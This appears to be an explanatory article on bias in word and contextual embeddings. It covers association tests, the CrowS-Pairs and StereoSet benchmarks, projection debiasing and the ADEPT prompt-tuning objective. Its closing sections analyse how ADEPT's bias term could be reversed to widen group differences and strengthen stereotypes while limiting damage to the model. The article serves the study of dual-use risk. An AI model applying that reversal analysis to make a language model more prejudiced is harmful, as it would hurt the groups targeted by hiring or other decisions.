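# Reversing debiasing objectives: can a method that reduces bias in embeddings be used to increase it?

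## How do embeddings carry stereotypes, and how is that measured and reduced?

Debiasing methods alter a language model so that it associates groups of people less closely with stereotypes. Many work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words and texts. The designer often defines a quantity to represent bias, then trains the model to reduce it. *ADEPT* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2022), for example, minimises a term that measures how differently a model relates two groups, such as men and women, to the same list of words. The same kind of training procedure can usually be used to increase such a quantity.

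A tool or finding is dual-use if it has a beneficial use but could also be used for harm. A debiasing method is dual-use if someone could run it in reverse to make a model more prejudiced.

### Stereotypes as unequal distances

A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, typically of about 300 numbers. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe derive these vectors from which words appear near each other in text. Much of the early bias research used GloVe vectors built from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text by counting how often words appeared within ten words of each other. Words used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure this closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

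A static embedding gives each word a single vector, so it combines the word's different uses. "Grandfather" names a relative, for example, but lawmakers also grandfather a regulation. Contextual models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which many debiasing studies use, compute a word's vector from the sentence around it, so the two uses of "grandfather" get different vectors. The drawback is that a stereotype is no longer confined to one vector per word and can show up in some sentences but not in others.

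Research on bias in embeddings divides the vocabulary into attribute words, which name a social group, as "uncle" and "aunt" do for gender, and neutral words, such as "science" or "nurse", which ought to have no tie to any group. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a neutral word shows bias when it is closer to one group's words than to another's. Being close to "woman" is not enough, because "nurse" should be near "woman", since nurses are people, and it is near "man" too. For an attribute word like "brother", unequal distances are part of the meaning. Someone therefore has to decide which words count as neutral, and Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that the choice is partly subjective. "Rabbi", for instance, is gendered in some Jewish congregations and not in others.

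"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" takes the analogy in its title from simple arithmetic on word vectors trained on Google News articles. A program generated 150 word pairs analogous to "she" and "he", and ten crowd workers rated them. For 29 of the pairs (19 percent), at least five workers judged the analogy to be a gender stereotype.

Embeddings encode facts as well as prejudice. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender association of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in each job, taken from American labour statistics. The same numbers in the vectors encode both a stereotype and a fact about the labour market, so a debiasing method that changes one also changes the other.

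### Association tests

The same paper introduced the most common bias score for embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Its model is a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It takes two equal-sized sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (say, technical and caring professions), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (say, male and female terms). For each target word $w$ it computes how much closer $w$ lies to $A$ than to $B$:

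$$s(w,A,B)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

The effect size then compares the two target sets, in units of the spread across all target words:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

In an invented example, "programmer" is closer to "man" than to "woman" by 0.10 and "engineer" by 0.06, while "nurse" is closer to "woman" by 0.12 and "librarian" by 0.04. The averages are 0.08 and −0.08, and the standard deviation of the four values is about 0.086, so $d$ is 1.86, out of a maximum of 2. A permutation test gives the significance level by reshuffling the target words between the two sets and counting how often the gap is larger by chance.

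In GloVe vectors, Caliskan and colleagues found effect sizes of 1.50 for associating flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, 1.81 for male names with career words and female names with family words, and 1.24 for male terms with science and female terms with arts.

The WEAT effect size can also be large when the associations are small. In the invented case, differences of a few hundredths in cosine produced a score near the maximum, because the formula divides by the spread and so discards the absolute size of the association. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that with a single word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2. They used this to make "door" significantly more male than "curtain" with one pair of attribute words, and significantly more female with another. They also showed that WEAT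 can report bias where there is none if one group's attribute words are simply more frequent in the training text. A larger WEAT score is evidence of a stronger stereotype only if the word lists are sensible and stay the same between measurements.

WEAT needs one vector per word, which contextual models do not produce. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into bland sentences such as "This is Katie." and applies the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors. On the career and family test, an average of GloVe vectors scored 1.74 and BERT scored 0.08, but May and colleagues warned against taking the lower score as evidence of progress. BERT gave a highly significant result for maths against arts and a non-significant one for science against arts, although the two tests probe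 nearly the same stereotype. They concluded that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and that cosine similarity may be an unsuitable measure for such models.

### Tests that use the model's own probabilities

Another approach compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences instead of examining its vectors. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses 1,508 sentence pairs collected from crowd workers in the United States, covering nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, religion, age and disability. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify a group. For example, one sentence describes a discovery as something nobody would expect from a female astrophysicist, and the other says the same of a male astrophysicist.

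The scoring takes some care, because a name like "John" is more common in training text than "Shaniqua", and a naive comparison would mistake frequency for prejudice. Nangia and colleagues therefore hold the differing words $M$ fixed and score only the shared words $U$. They hide the shared words one at a time and add up the log-probabilities with which the model fills them back in:

$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_{u\in U}\log P(u\mid U_{\setminus u},M)$$

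The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence gets the higher value. The ideal score is 50. BERT scored 60.5, RoBERTa 64.1 and ALBERT 67.0.

BERT, the least biased of the three, was also the weakest on most language tasks, and Nangia and colleagues thought debiasing might make a model less capable. A model that produces pure noise also scores 50, because it picks each sentence half the time, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish a fair model from a broken one.

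StereoSet has a control for this. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, gave each of their 16,995 test items three continuations: a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and something unrelated. A sentence about a housekeeper, for example, can end by calling her a Mexican, an American or "a round". Three scores follow:

- The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful continuation above the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
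- The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.
- The combined score (icat) merges them:

$$icat=lms\times\frac{\min(ss,\,100-ss)}{50}$$

A perfect model gets 100, a model that always picks the stereotype gets 0, and one that chooses at random gets 50 on all three.

The combined score, icat, can rank a badly damaged model above a fluent but prejudiced one. A fluent model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 70 gets an icat of 54, while a damaged model with an lms of 60 and a perfectly neutral ss of 50 gets 60. Anyone who wants to know whether an intervention changed a model's bias or its competence has to look at lms and ss separately. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) converts the StereoSet result into a bias score from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and this score can also confuse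 bias with competence. Under its formula, a model that always chose the unrelated option would get the worst possible bias score even though it never chose a stereotype.

Both datasets have flaws. Nangia and colleagues had crowd workers check samples from each, and 80 percent of the CrowS-Pairs examples passed, compared with 62 percent of the StereoSet examples. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, adds that the short, isolated sentences in CrowS-Pairs miss biases that appear only in longer passages.

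### Bias in an application

All the scores so far are intrinsic measures, which researchers compute from the embeddings or from the model's own probabilities. Extrinsic measures assess how an application behaves, especially whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether intrinsic scores predict extrinsic ones in two applications.

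One is coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. The standard test is WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built from 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In each sentence two people interact and a pronoun refers to one of them. The pronoun's gender never settles which one; the reader has to use the meaning or the grammar. Half the sentences link the pronoun to the occupation that stereotype suggests and half go against it, and an unbiased system does equally well on both. Across three systems of different design, accuracy was on average 21.1 points higher on the stereotypical half. (The unit is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many links a system finds with how many of its links are right.)

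Zhao and colleagues also traced part of the gap to the embeddings. On sentences that require world knowledge, a neural system trained on text with the names masked showed a gap of 21.3 points. Replacing its GloVe vectors with debiased ones reduced the gap to 7.9 points and barely changed its accuracy on ordinary text. So the geometry of embeddings can affect what an application does, at least in this system.

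The other application is hate speech detection. A detector can harm a group by wrongly flagging harmless posts by or about its members, which censors them, or by missing abuse aimed at them, which leaves them exposed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore labelled ten thousand English tweets by the gender of the target and measured the gaps between groups in precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the detector flags).

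### Comparing whole patterns

WEAT summarizes a group's relation to the vocabulary as a difference of averages. A debiasing objective can instead convert each group's closeness to every neutral word into a probability distribution over those words, then measure how far apart the two groups' distributions are.

The basic tool is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In words, it is the average, under distribution $p$, of the logarithm of how much more probable $p$ makes each outcome than $q$ does:

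$$KL(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Suppose one group's closeness to "science" and "nurse" is split (0.5, 0.5) and the other's is split (0.9, 0.1). With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.74 in one direction and 0.53 in the other. It grows without bound as $q$'s probability for an outcome approaches zero while $p$'s remains high.

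The Jensen-Shannon divergence repairs both features. It measures each distribution against the average of the two, $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$, and takes the mean:

$$JS(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12 KL(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 KL(q\,\|\,m)$$

For the two groups above, it comes to about 0.15 whichever group goes first, and in base 2 it cannot exceed 1. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), a debiasing paper, uses the general form, which averages each group's divergence from the common mean and works for any number of groups.

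### Debiasing by projection, and what it left behind

The first well-known debiasing method came from Bolukbasi and colleagues in the paper that found the homemaker analogy. They took ten gendered word pairs, such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction $g$ accounted for most of the variation among the differences. They treated that direction as gender. The method then has two steps. "Neutralize" removes from every neutral word the part of its vector that lies along $g$ and rescales what is left to length 1:

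$$\vec w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

"Equalize" adjusts pairs of attribute words so that they differ only along $g$. Afterwards "babysit" is exactly as far from "grandmother" as from "grandfather".

This worked very well by the measures of the day. The share of stereotyped analogies fell from 19 to 6 percent, and the embedding's scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by at most 0.4 points. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a gentler version, which searches for a transformation of the whole embedding that limits both the change in similarities between words and the overlap of neutral words with the gender direction, with a weight to balance the two. This version removed less bias, but its design, with one term for bias and another for preserving the embedding, became a common pattern.

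Three years later, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the gender bias survived debiasing. The researchers took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the original lean for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words to predict the original lean, and it was correct for 88.88 percent of 4,000 other words, where guessing would give 50 percent. A second debiasing method, which confines gender to one coordinate during training so that users can drop it, did no better overall. Clustering matched the original lean for 85.6 percent of the words, and the classifier was correct for 96.53 percent.

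Projection changes a neutral word's relation to "he" and "she" but mostly preserves its relations to other neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "woman" than to "man", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argued that these clusters are the practical danger, because a program that screens résumés can learn from them to favour men without processing any gendered words.

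Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a version of projection removes bias completely, but only with respect to the word pairs that define the direction. A word made neutral between "man" and "woman" can still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman", because the difference between the vectors in the second pair need not be parallel to the difference between those in the first.

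## How does the ADEPT objective reduce bias, and what did its authors say about reversing it?

ADEPT adapts the two-part design of Bolukbasi and colleagues' gentler method to BERT, with one term that lowers bias and another that protects the embedding. Yang and colleagues posted the paper in November 2022, and the AI conference AAAI published it in 2023. They worried most about what they call imbalance, where a method removes bias by wrecking the model. They note that a model with random weights should be completely unbiased but would be useless.

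### From word lists to a measure of bias

For gender, the method starts with one list of neutral words and two lists of attribute words, matched so that "uncle" in the male list has the same position as "aunt" in the female list. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues give a toy version with "engineer", "scientist", "teacher" and "librarian" as the neutral words. The next step is to collect real sentences that contain the listed words, because the researchers want a more natural variety of contexts than templates offer. The gender experiments used 20,710 sentences with neutral words and 44,683 with attribute words for each gender, all from a corpus of news commentary.

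Since BERT's vector for a word varies with the sentence, ADEPT averages the vectors of all the male words across all their sentences into one prototype, and does the same for the female words. Yang and colleagues expect the influence of individual sentences to average out. A very common word could still dominate a prototype, so they dropped attribute words with fewer than 30 sentences and used the same number of sentences for both words in a pair. They credit both changes with better performance, but the evidence is weak. The combined StereoSet score rose from 65.28 to 65.61 with the first change and to 65.34 with the second, while the CrowS-Pairs score moved slightly further from its ideal of 50 in both cases.

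The next step converts distances into probabilities. Let $e^{i}$ be the prototype of group $i$ and $n_j$ the embedding of neutral word $j$. ADEPT places a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve of width $\rho$ around the prototype, reads off its height at each neutral word, and divides by the total:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert e^{i}-n_j\rVert^2/2\rho^2\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(-\lVert e^{i}-n_k\rVert^2/2\rho^2\right)}$$

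The result is a list of probabilities $P^{i}$, one for each neutral word, which add up to 1. (Yang and colleagues call this function "Distance", although a higher value means that the word is closer.) The bias term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the groups' lists, summed over every pair of groups:

$$L_{bias}=\sum_{i<j} JS\left(P^{i}\,\|\,P^{j}\right)$$

Suppose the male prototype lies at a distance of 20 from "scientist" and 25 from "librarian", and the female prototype lies at 25 from "scientist" and 20 from "librarian". With $\rho = 15$, as in the paper, the male list is (0.62, 0.38) and the female list is (0.38, 0.62). The divergence between them, which training is meant to reduce to zero, is about 0.04 in base-2 logarithms.

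Because each list is divided by its own total, the bias term depends only on relative closeness. If the male prototype moved so that its squared distance to every neutral word grew by the same amount, neither its probabilities nor the bias term would change. The term also represents each group only by its average. Yang and colleagues say they aim to pull paired words such as "uncle" and "aunt" together, but the formula never compares the two words directly, so one pair could stay far apart while the averages agree.

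### Keeping the model useful

The representation term penalises departures from the original model. In its ideal form, it would compute the same kind of probabilities between every two words in the vocabulary, before and after debiasing, and measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two tables. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so each table would have some 900 million cells. ADEPT therefore uses a cheaper version:

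$$L_{representation}=KL\left(M(S)\,\|\,M'(S)\right)$$

Here $M(S)$ is the set of the original model's internal vectors on the collected sentences, and $M'(S)$ is the set of the debiased model's vectors on the same sentences. The vectors have to be normalised before they can be treated as probability distributions, but Yang and colleagues do not describe this step.

The full objective is a weighted sum:

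$$L=L_{bias}+\lambda L_{representation},\qquad \lambda=\tfrac{7}{3}$$

This amounts to weights of 0.3 on bias and 0.7 on preservation. The two terms have different scales, so these weights do not mean that preservation matters more than twice as much.

In each round of training, the program recomputes the embeddings, the prototypes and the two terms, then calculates which small changes would lower $L$ and makes them. ADEPT uses prompt tuning, so these changes affect only a "prompt" added in front of the input, while the model itself stays frozen. The prompt consists of numbers that behave like extra words but correspond to no actual words. Removing it restores the original BERT. With 40 of these artificial words, Yang and colleagues trained 1.97 million parameters, whereas fine-tuning BERT-large, the larger of the two standard BERT models, would have meant training 335 million. The 1.97 million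 total fits a design that adds two vectors of 1,024 numbers per artificial word in each of the model's 24 layers.

Yang and colleagues describe ADEPT as the first use of prompt tuning for debiasing. Others soon followed. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) combined several such lightweight methods with training text in which they had swapped the words for different groups. The ADEPT objective also works without prompt tuning. When Yang and colleagues used it to train all of BERT's weights, it still reduced bias, though less than prompt tuning did on most tests.

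### The method ADEPT was meant to improve on

The baseline in the paper is DPCE, which Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, designed to fine-tune the whole model. It also has a bias term and a preservation term, but a different idea of what an unbiased word looks like. For each neutral word $t$ in sentence $x$, and each attribute word $a$ with average vector $v(a)$, the bias term is

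$$L_{DPCE}=\sum_{t}\sum_{x}\sum_{a}\left(v(a)^{\top}E(t,x)\right)^2$$

where $E(t,x)$ is the neutral word's embedding. The sum is zero only when every neutral word is at right angles to every attribute word. So DPCE tries to remove all trace of gender from "nurse", whereas ADEPT allows "nurse" to stay close to "woman" provided that it is equally close, relative to the other neutral words, to "man". The preservation term in DPCE is the squared distance between old and new embeddings. It covers only the sentences with attribute words, and ADEPT's covers the neutral sentences as well.

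Kaneko and Bollegala tested DPCE on smaller models than BERT-large, measuring general ability with five language-understanding tasks from the GLUE collection. BERT's average fell only from 75.8 to 74.9, but RoBERTa's fell from 80.6 to 68.7 and ALBERT's from 79.2 to 67.5. They suspected that fine-tuning of any kind damages these two models more easily. A control experiment supports this suspicion. When they assigned the words at random, so that the procedure no longer targeted gender stereotypes, RoBERTa still fell to 66.5 and ALBERT to 66.7.

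### What happened to BERT-large

Yang and colleagues compared the original BERT-large with DPCE and both versions of ADEPT. The ideal score is 0 on SEAT and 50 on CrowS-Pairs and the StereoSet stereotype score (ss). Higher is better on the StereoSet language modelling score (lms) and the GLUE tasks in the last four rows.

| Test | Original | DPCE | ADEPT, all weights trained | ADEPT, prompt only |
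|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT: names, career/family | 0.369 | 0.936 | 0.328 | 0.120 |
| SEAT: terms, maths/arts | 0.418 | −0.812 | −0.270 | −0.571 |
| SEAT: terms, science/arts | −0.259 | −0.938 | −0.140 | 0.132 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 55.73 | 47.71 | 52.29 | 48.85 |
| StereoSet gender, ss | 59.7 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 56.0 |
| StereoSet gender, lms | 86.3 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| StereoSet overall, ss | 58.2 | 51.5 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
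| StereoSet overall, lms | 84.2 | 58.0 | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.8 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 83.1 | 70.3 | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 69.3 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 53.5 | 45.1 | 46.5 | 47.9 |

ADEPT with a prompt did well on most of the bias tests. Its CrowS-Pairs score went from 55.73 to 48.85, slightly past the ideal, and its combined StereoSet score (icat) rose from 70.3 to 74.8. But on the test of maths against arts, it increased the measured bias even though its objective had not been reversed. The effect size went from 0.418 to −0.571, which means the association became stronger and female terms were now closer to maths. DPCE overshot further on the same test, and on the career and family test it more than doubled the ordinary stereotype.

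BERT lost little general ability. Prompt-only ADEPT slightly lowered both language modelling scores. Yang and colleagues write that it has the best such score "across domains", but in their table the original model is best on gender and the fully trained version is best overall. They also write that ADEPT improves BERT on most of the GLUE tasks, which is true, but by very narrow margins. The percentages fit the public development sets, which have 277 questions for RTE and 71 for WNLI. If those sets were used, ADEPT got one more answer right on RTE and four fewer on WNLI. When the researchers trained the prompt along with the model for each task, WNLI rose to 56.3, two more right answers than the original model. The table doesn't show how much scores varied across repeated runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

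The rows also come from two different stages of training. The SEAT and GLUE results come from a model trained for ten epochs (full passes through the data), while the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet results come from one saved after 500 steps. Yang and colleagues chose the earlier model for CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet because those benchmarks reuse BERT's original word predictor, which needs embeddings that have changed as little as possible. The ten-epoch model therefore has no language modelling score. It does have GLUE scores, but each GLUE task involves further training, which can repair some damage.

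DPCE did much worse. Its overall language modelling score fell from 84 to 58, where random choice gives 50. Its overall stereotype score of 51.5 is the best in the table, but a model this damaged will score close to 50 anyway. On the gender sentences, where its language modelling score held up, its stereotype score did not change.

Yang and colleagues use a plot of the embeddings to explain the damage. DPCE had split gendered and neutral words into separate clusters, so the difference between "he" and "she" became negligible compared with their distance from the neutral words. In the plot for ADEPT, paired words moved together and the other relations between words remained. Yang and colleagues made similar plots for religion, with separate prototypes for Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Before debiasing, "terrorist" was the neutral word closest to any religious group, and it appeared beside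 the Islamic words. Afterwards, it was hardly closer to one religion than to another. This is encouraging, but the evidence for religion is only a plot, without a benchmark score.

The comparison may be unfair to DPCE. Yang and colleagues used the settings that Kaneko and Bollegala had published for smaller models. They also tried a learning rate ten times lower, and report that training remained unstable and the SEAT scores collapsed. Still, DPCE lowered the smaller BERT's GLUE score by less than one point, so its failure on BERT-large could be due to poor settings as much as a poor objective.

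### After BERT

ADEPT came at the end of a period when debiasing mostly meant adjusting the embeddings of models like BERT. Debiasing work on large language models has shifted towards the text they produce. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides training-based methods into those that improve the training data and those that teach the model through instructions and examples. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) compares four prompting methods and four training methods on seven models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini. One of the training methods uses pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical responses to teach the model to prefer the anti-stereotypical ones.

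The trade-off between bias and ability persists in models newer than BERT. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods on ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias often changed others, sometimes for the worse, and could make a model less coherent. Larger models were harmed less.

The form of the ADEPT objective has survived as well. Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, ask a model questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, and compare the probabilities it gives to "women" and "men". One term in their objective penalises the squared gap between the two probabilities:

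$$L_{gap}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(p(y_{stereo}\mid x)-p(y_{anti}\mid x)\right)^2\right]$$

Another term is a Kullback-Leibler penalty for departing from the original model on neutral prompts. These terms serve roughly the same purposes as ADEPT's two terms, but apply to answers instead of embeddings. Arzaghi and colleagues added the gap term because only pushing stereotyped answers down can go too far and produce the opposite bias, much as ADEPT did on maths and arts.

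### The warning about reversal

Yang and colleagues raise the possibility of misuse in one sentence of their paper's ethics statement. They write that someone could reverse their construction to make the attribute words "as different in distance from the neutral words as possible", but they "expect that this would cause the embeddings to degrade", making them ineffective for causing deliberate harm.

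Reversal is almost certainly possible, because training lowers the bias term by calculating how it responds to small changes in the prompt, and the same calculation shows which changes would raise it. But Yang and colleagues describe the reversal loosely. Pushing attribute words away from all neutral words would not necessarily make a model more prejudiced, since the bias term stays the same if the squared distances all grow equally. To strengthen a stereotype, the two groups' patterns would have to diverge, which is presumably what they meant.

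Yang and colleagues predict that reversal would damage the model, but they give no argument for this. The prediction depends heavily on the representation term, which the ethics statement does not mention. Reversing the entire objective would reward the model for departing from the original, so damage would be likely, but reversing only the bias term would keep the penalty on damage. Yang and colleagues had just seen DPCE lower a language modelling score by 26 points, which may have made collapse seem the natural result of a poorly chosen objective. Their own method, however, changed several bias scores with little damage, at least when reducing them. About eight months later, *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced a debiasing method whose first stage deliberately pushes the groups apart, with a constraint to keep that stage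 from degrading the semantic space.

Whether damage to the model would prevent harm depends on how severe it is and what the model is used for. Nobody would use a model that had lost most of its language ability. ADEPT's model lost two points of its language modelling score on gender sentences. A model with that much damage could still sort résumés, one of the uses Yang and colleagues mention as a reason to debias models. Prompt tuning also leaves the underlying weights unchanged, so any damage would appear only while the prompt was attached.

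Yang and colleagues tested none of these claims, because all of their experiments try to lower bias. They cite a study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues in the same ethics statement, but do not mention that those researchers had already run debiasing methods backwards to produce more biased embeddings.

### Do bias scores matter outside the model?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can neither establish nor rule out a causal link between reducing bias in a model and reducing discrimination. They cite Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and bias in applications across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish. Yang and colleagues object that WEAT was the only established intrinsic measure in that study. The study also covered only static embeddings, although Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought a more complicated model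 was unlikely to change the result.

This uncertainty applies to reversal too. If lowering a bias score does not reliably make an application fairer, someone could raise $L_{bias}$ without producing a model that treats people worse.

Later research has not settled whether bias carries over from a model to its applications. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) cites some studies that find it does and others that find no link. One suspected cause of the disagreement is that researchers measure bias in models and applications with incompatible metrics. Using the same metric for both, the paper finds that bias in a pre-trained model can carry over.

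Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which signal a privileged background. When asked to guess a person's status, seven models rated people with elite surnames as significantly more likely to be high status than people with common ones, in one case by 62 percentage points. The models then scored applications that were identical except for the name, for purposes such as hiring and legal aid. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, and the other three did not consistently favor elite surnames. The correlation between status association and unequal treatment was 0.20 across the eight models, but eight models are too few to rule out a real link. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07.

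Arzaghi and colleagues got a more positive result when they debiased three language models and then used them to make predictions from data on credit, employment and income. In most settings, the predictions became fairer between men and women, without a significant loss of accuracy. Because the researchers changed the bias themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between different models, and it suggests that increasing bias could also affect predictions. But the questions used for debiasing were about money and work, close to the decisions in the test. ADEPT works on general associations between groups and neutral words, which may have less influence on a particular decision.

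## What does changing the sign of the objective do to the geometry?

Yang and colleagues describe the reversal of ADEPT only in words, but their formula for the bias term is precise enough to show what a reversed version would do. Changing the sign of that term would make training raise the divergence between the groups instead of lowering it. Conclusions drawn from the formula rest on algebra rather than experiment, and a real reversed model could behave differently.

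### Which movements raise the bias term

The bias term compares two lists of probabilities, one for each group, and each probability depends on the squared distance between the group's prototype $e^i$ and a neutral word $n_j$. That squared distance has three parts:

$$\lVert e^{i}-n_j\rVert^2=\lVert e^{i}\rVert^2-2\,e^{i}\cdot n_j+\lVert n_j\rVert^2$$

The first part, the squared length of the prototype, is the same for every neutral word. It therefore appears as a common factor in the numerator and the denominator of the probability, and cancels:

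$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(\left(e^{i}\cdot n_j-\tfrac12\lVert n_j\rVert^2\right)/\rho^2\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\left(e^{i}\cdot n_k-\tfrac12\lVert n_k\rVert^2\right)/\rho^2\right)}$$

To compare the groups, take two neutral words, $j$ and $k$, and ask how strongly each group favours $j$ over $k$. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the groups is

$$\log\frac{p_{j|1}}{p_{k|1}}-\log\frac{p_{j|2}}{p_{k|2}}=\frac{(e^{1}-e^{2})\cdot(n_j-n_k)}{\rho^2}$$

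If this is zero for every pair of neutral words, the two lists are identical, and ADEPT measures no difference in how the groups relate to the vocabulary. The right-hand side depends on the gap between the prototypes only through its inner product with the differences between neutral words, so a gap at right angles to all those differences contributes nothing, however wide it is.

Driving "uncle" and "aunt" apart would therefore improve a reversed ADEPT's objective only if it moved them apart along a line that also separates neutral words. Such a line might have "engineer" towards one end and "nurse" towards the other, which can fairly be described as a stereotype.

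The number of directions in which the prototypes could move apart without changing the bias term depends on whether ADEPT keeps one embedding per neutral word or one per sentence. With one per word, the embeddings of 100 neutral words can differ along at most 99 directions. A BERT-large vector has 1,024 dimensions, so movement in at least 925 directions would leave the bias term unchanged. But ADEPT takes its neutral embeddings from thousands of sentences. If it keeps a separate embedding for each sentence, they may differ at least slightly in every direction, and few movements would have no effect on the bias term at all.

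### An example on a line

In a simple example with $\rho=1$, three neutral words lie on a line, with "nurse" at −0.5, "teacher" at 0 and "engineer" at 0.5. The female prototype is at −1 and the male prototype is at 1. The male prototype is 1.5 from "nurse", 1 from "teacher" and 0.5 from "engineer", which gives it the probabilities (0.18, 0.33, 0.49). The female prototype has the same probabilities in reverse order, (0.49, 0.33, 0.18). The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is about 0.107 bits, using base-2 logarithms.

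The table shows what happens as the prototypes move symmetrically along the line while the neutral words stay in place.

| Prototypes at | Male probabilities for "nurse", "teacher", "engineer" | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.24, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.028 |
| ±1 | 0.18, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.107 |
| ±2 | 0.09, 0.27, 0.64 | 0.346 |
| ±5 | 0.01, 0.08, 0.91 | 0.862 |
| ±10 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.992 |

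If the prototypes stay at ±1 along the line, but the male one moves 10 units above it and the female one 10 units below, the distance between them grows from 2 to about 20, while the divergence remains 0.107 bits.

The neutral words can also move, because ADEPT computes both kinds of embedding with the same prompt attached. With the prototypes fixed at ±1, moving "nurse" and "engineer" to −1 and 1 raises the divergence to 0.308 bits. Reversed training could therefore strengthen a stereotype by changing the model's representation of "engineer" while barely changing that of "uncle".

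Simply lengthening the vectors also raises the bias term, without adding a new stereotype. If every vector in the original example doubles in length, so that the prototypes are at ±2 and the outer neutral words at ±1, the divergence rises from 0.107 to 0.714 bits. The angles between the vectors don't change, so a score based on cosine similarity, like WEAT or SEAT, stays the same. BERT limits this effect because it rescales its vectors in every layer, and ADEPT keeps the weights that do the rescaling frozen. Still, a higher bias term doesn't prove that a model is more biased, even by other intrinsic measures.

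With the published setting of $\rho=15$, the embeddings have to move much further. In the earlier example with "scientist" and "librarian", distances of 20 and 25 gave a divergence of only about 0.04 bits. Raising the divergence to half a bit would take distances of about 20 and 36.6.

### A ceiling and a flat start

For two groups, the divergence approaches its limit of 1 bit when nearly all of each group's probability is on words that have almost none in the other group. With three groups, as in the religion experiment, the sum over all pairs cannot exceed 3 bits.

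In the last rows of the table, which approach the limit, 99 percent of the male prototype's probability is on "engineer", so its relation to the three words is no longer graded. The same would happen with a longer list. Nearly all of each group's probability could fall on a single neutral word, different for each group, and the bias term would be near its maximum even though the remaining words carried almost no stereotype. A reversed objective pushed to its limit would thus tend to produce an exaggerated stereotype based on a few words, and someone who wanted a broad and plausible prejudice would have to stop well before that.

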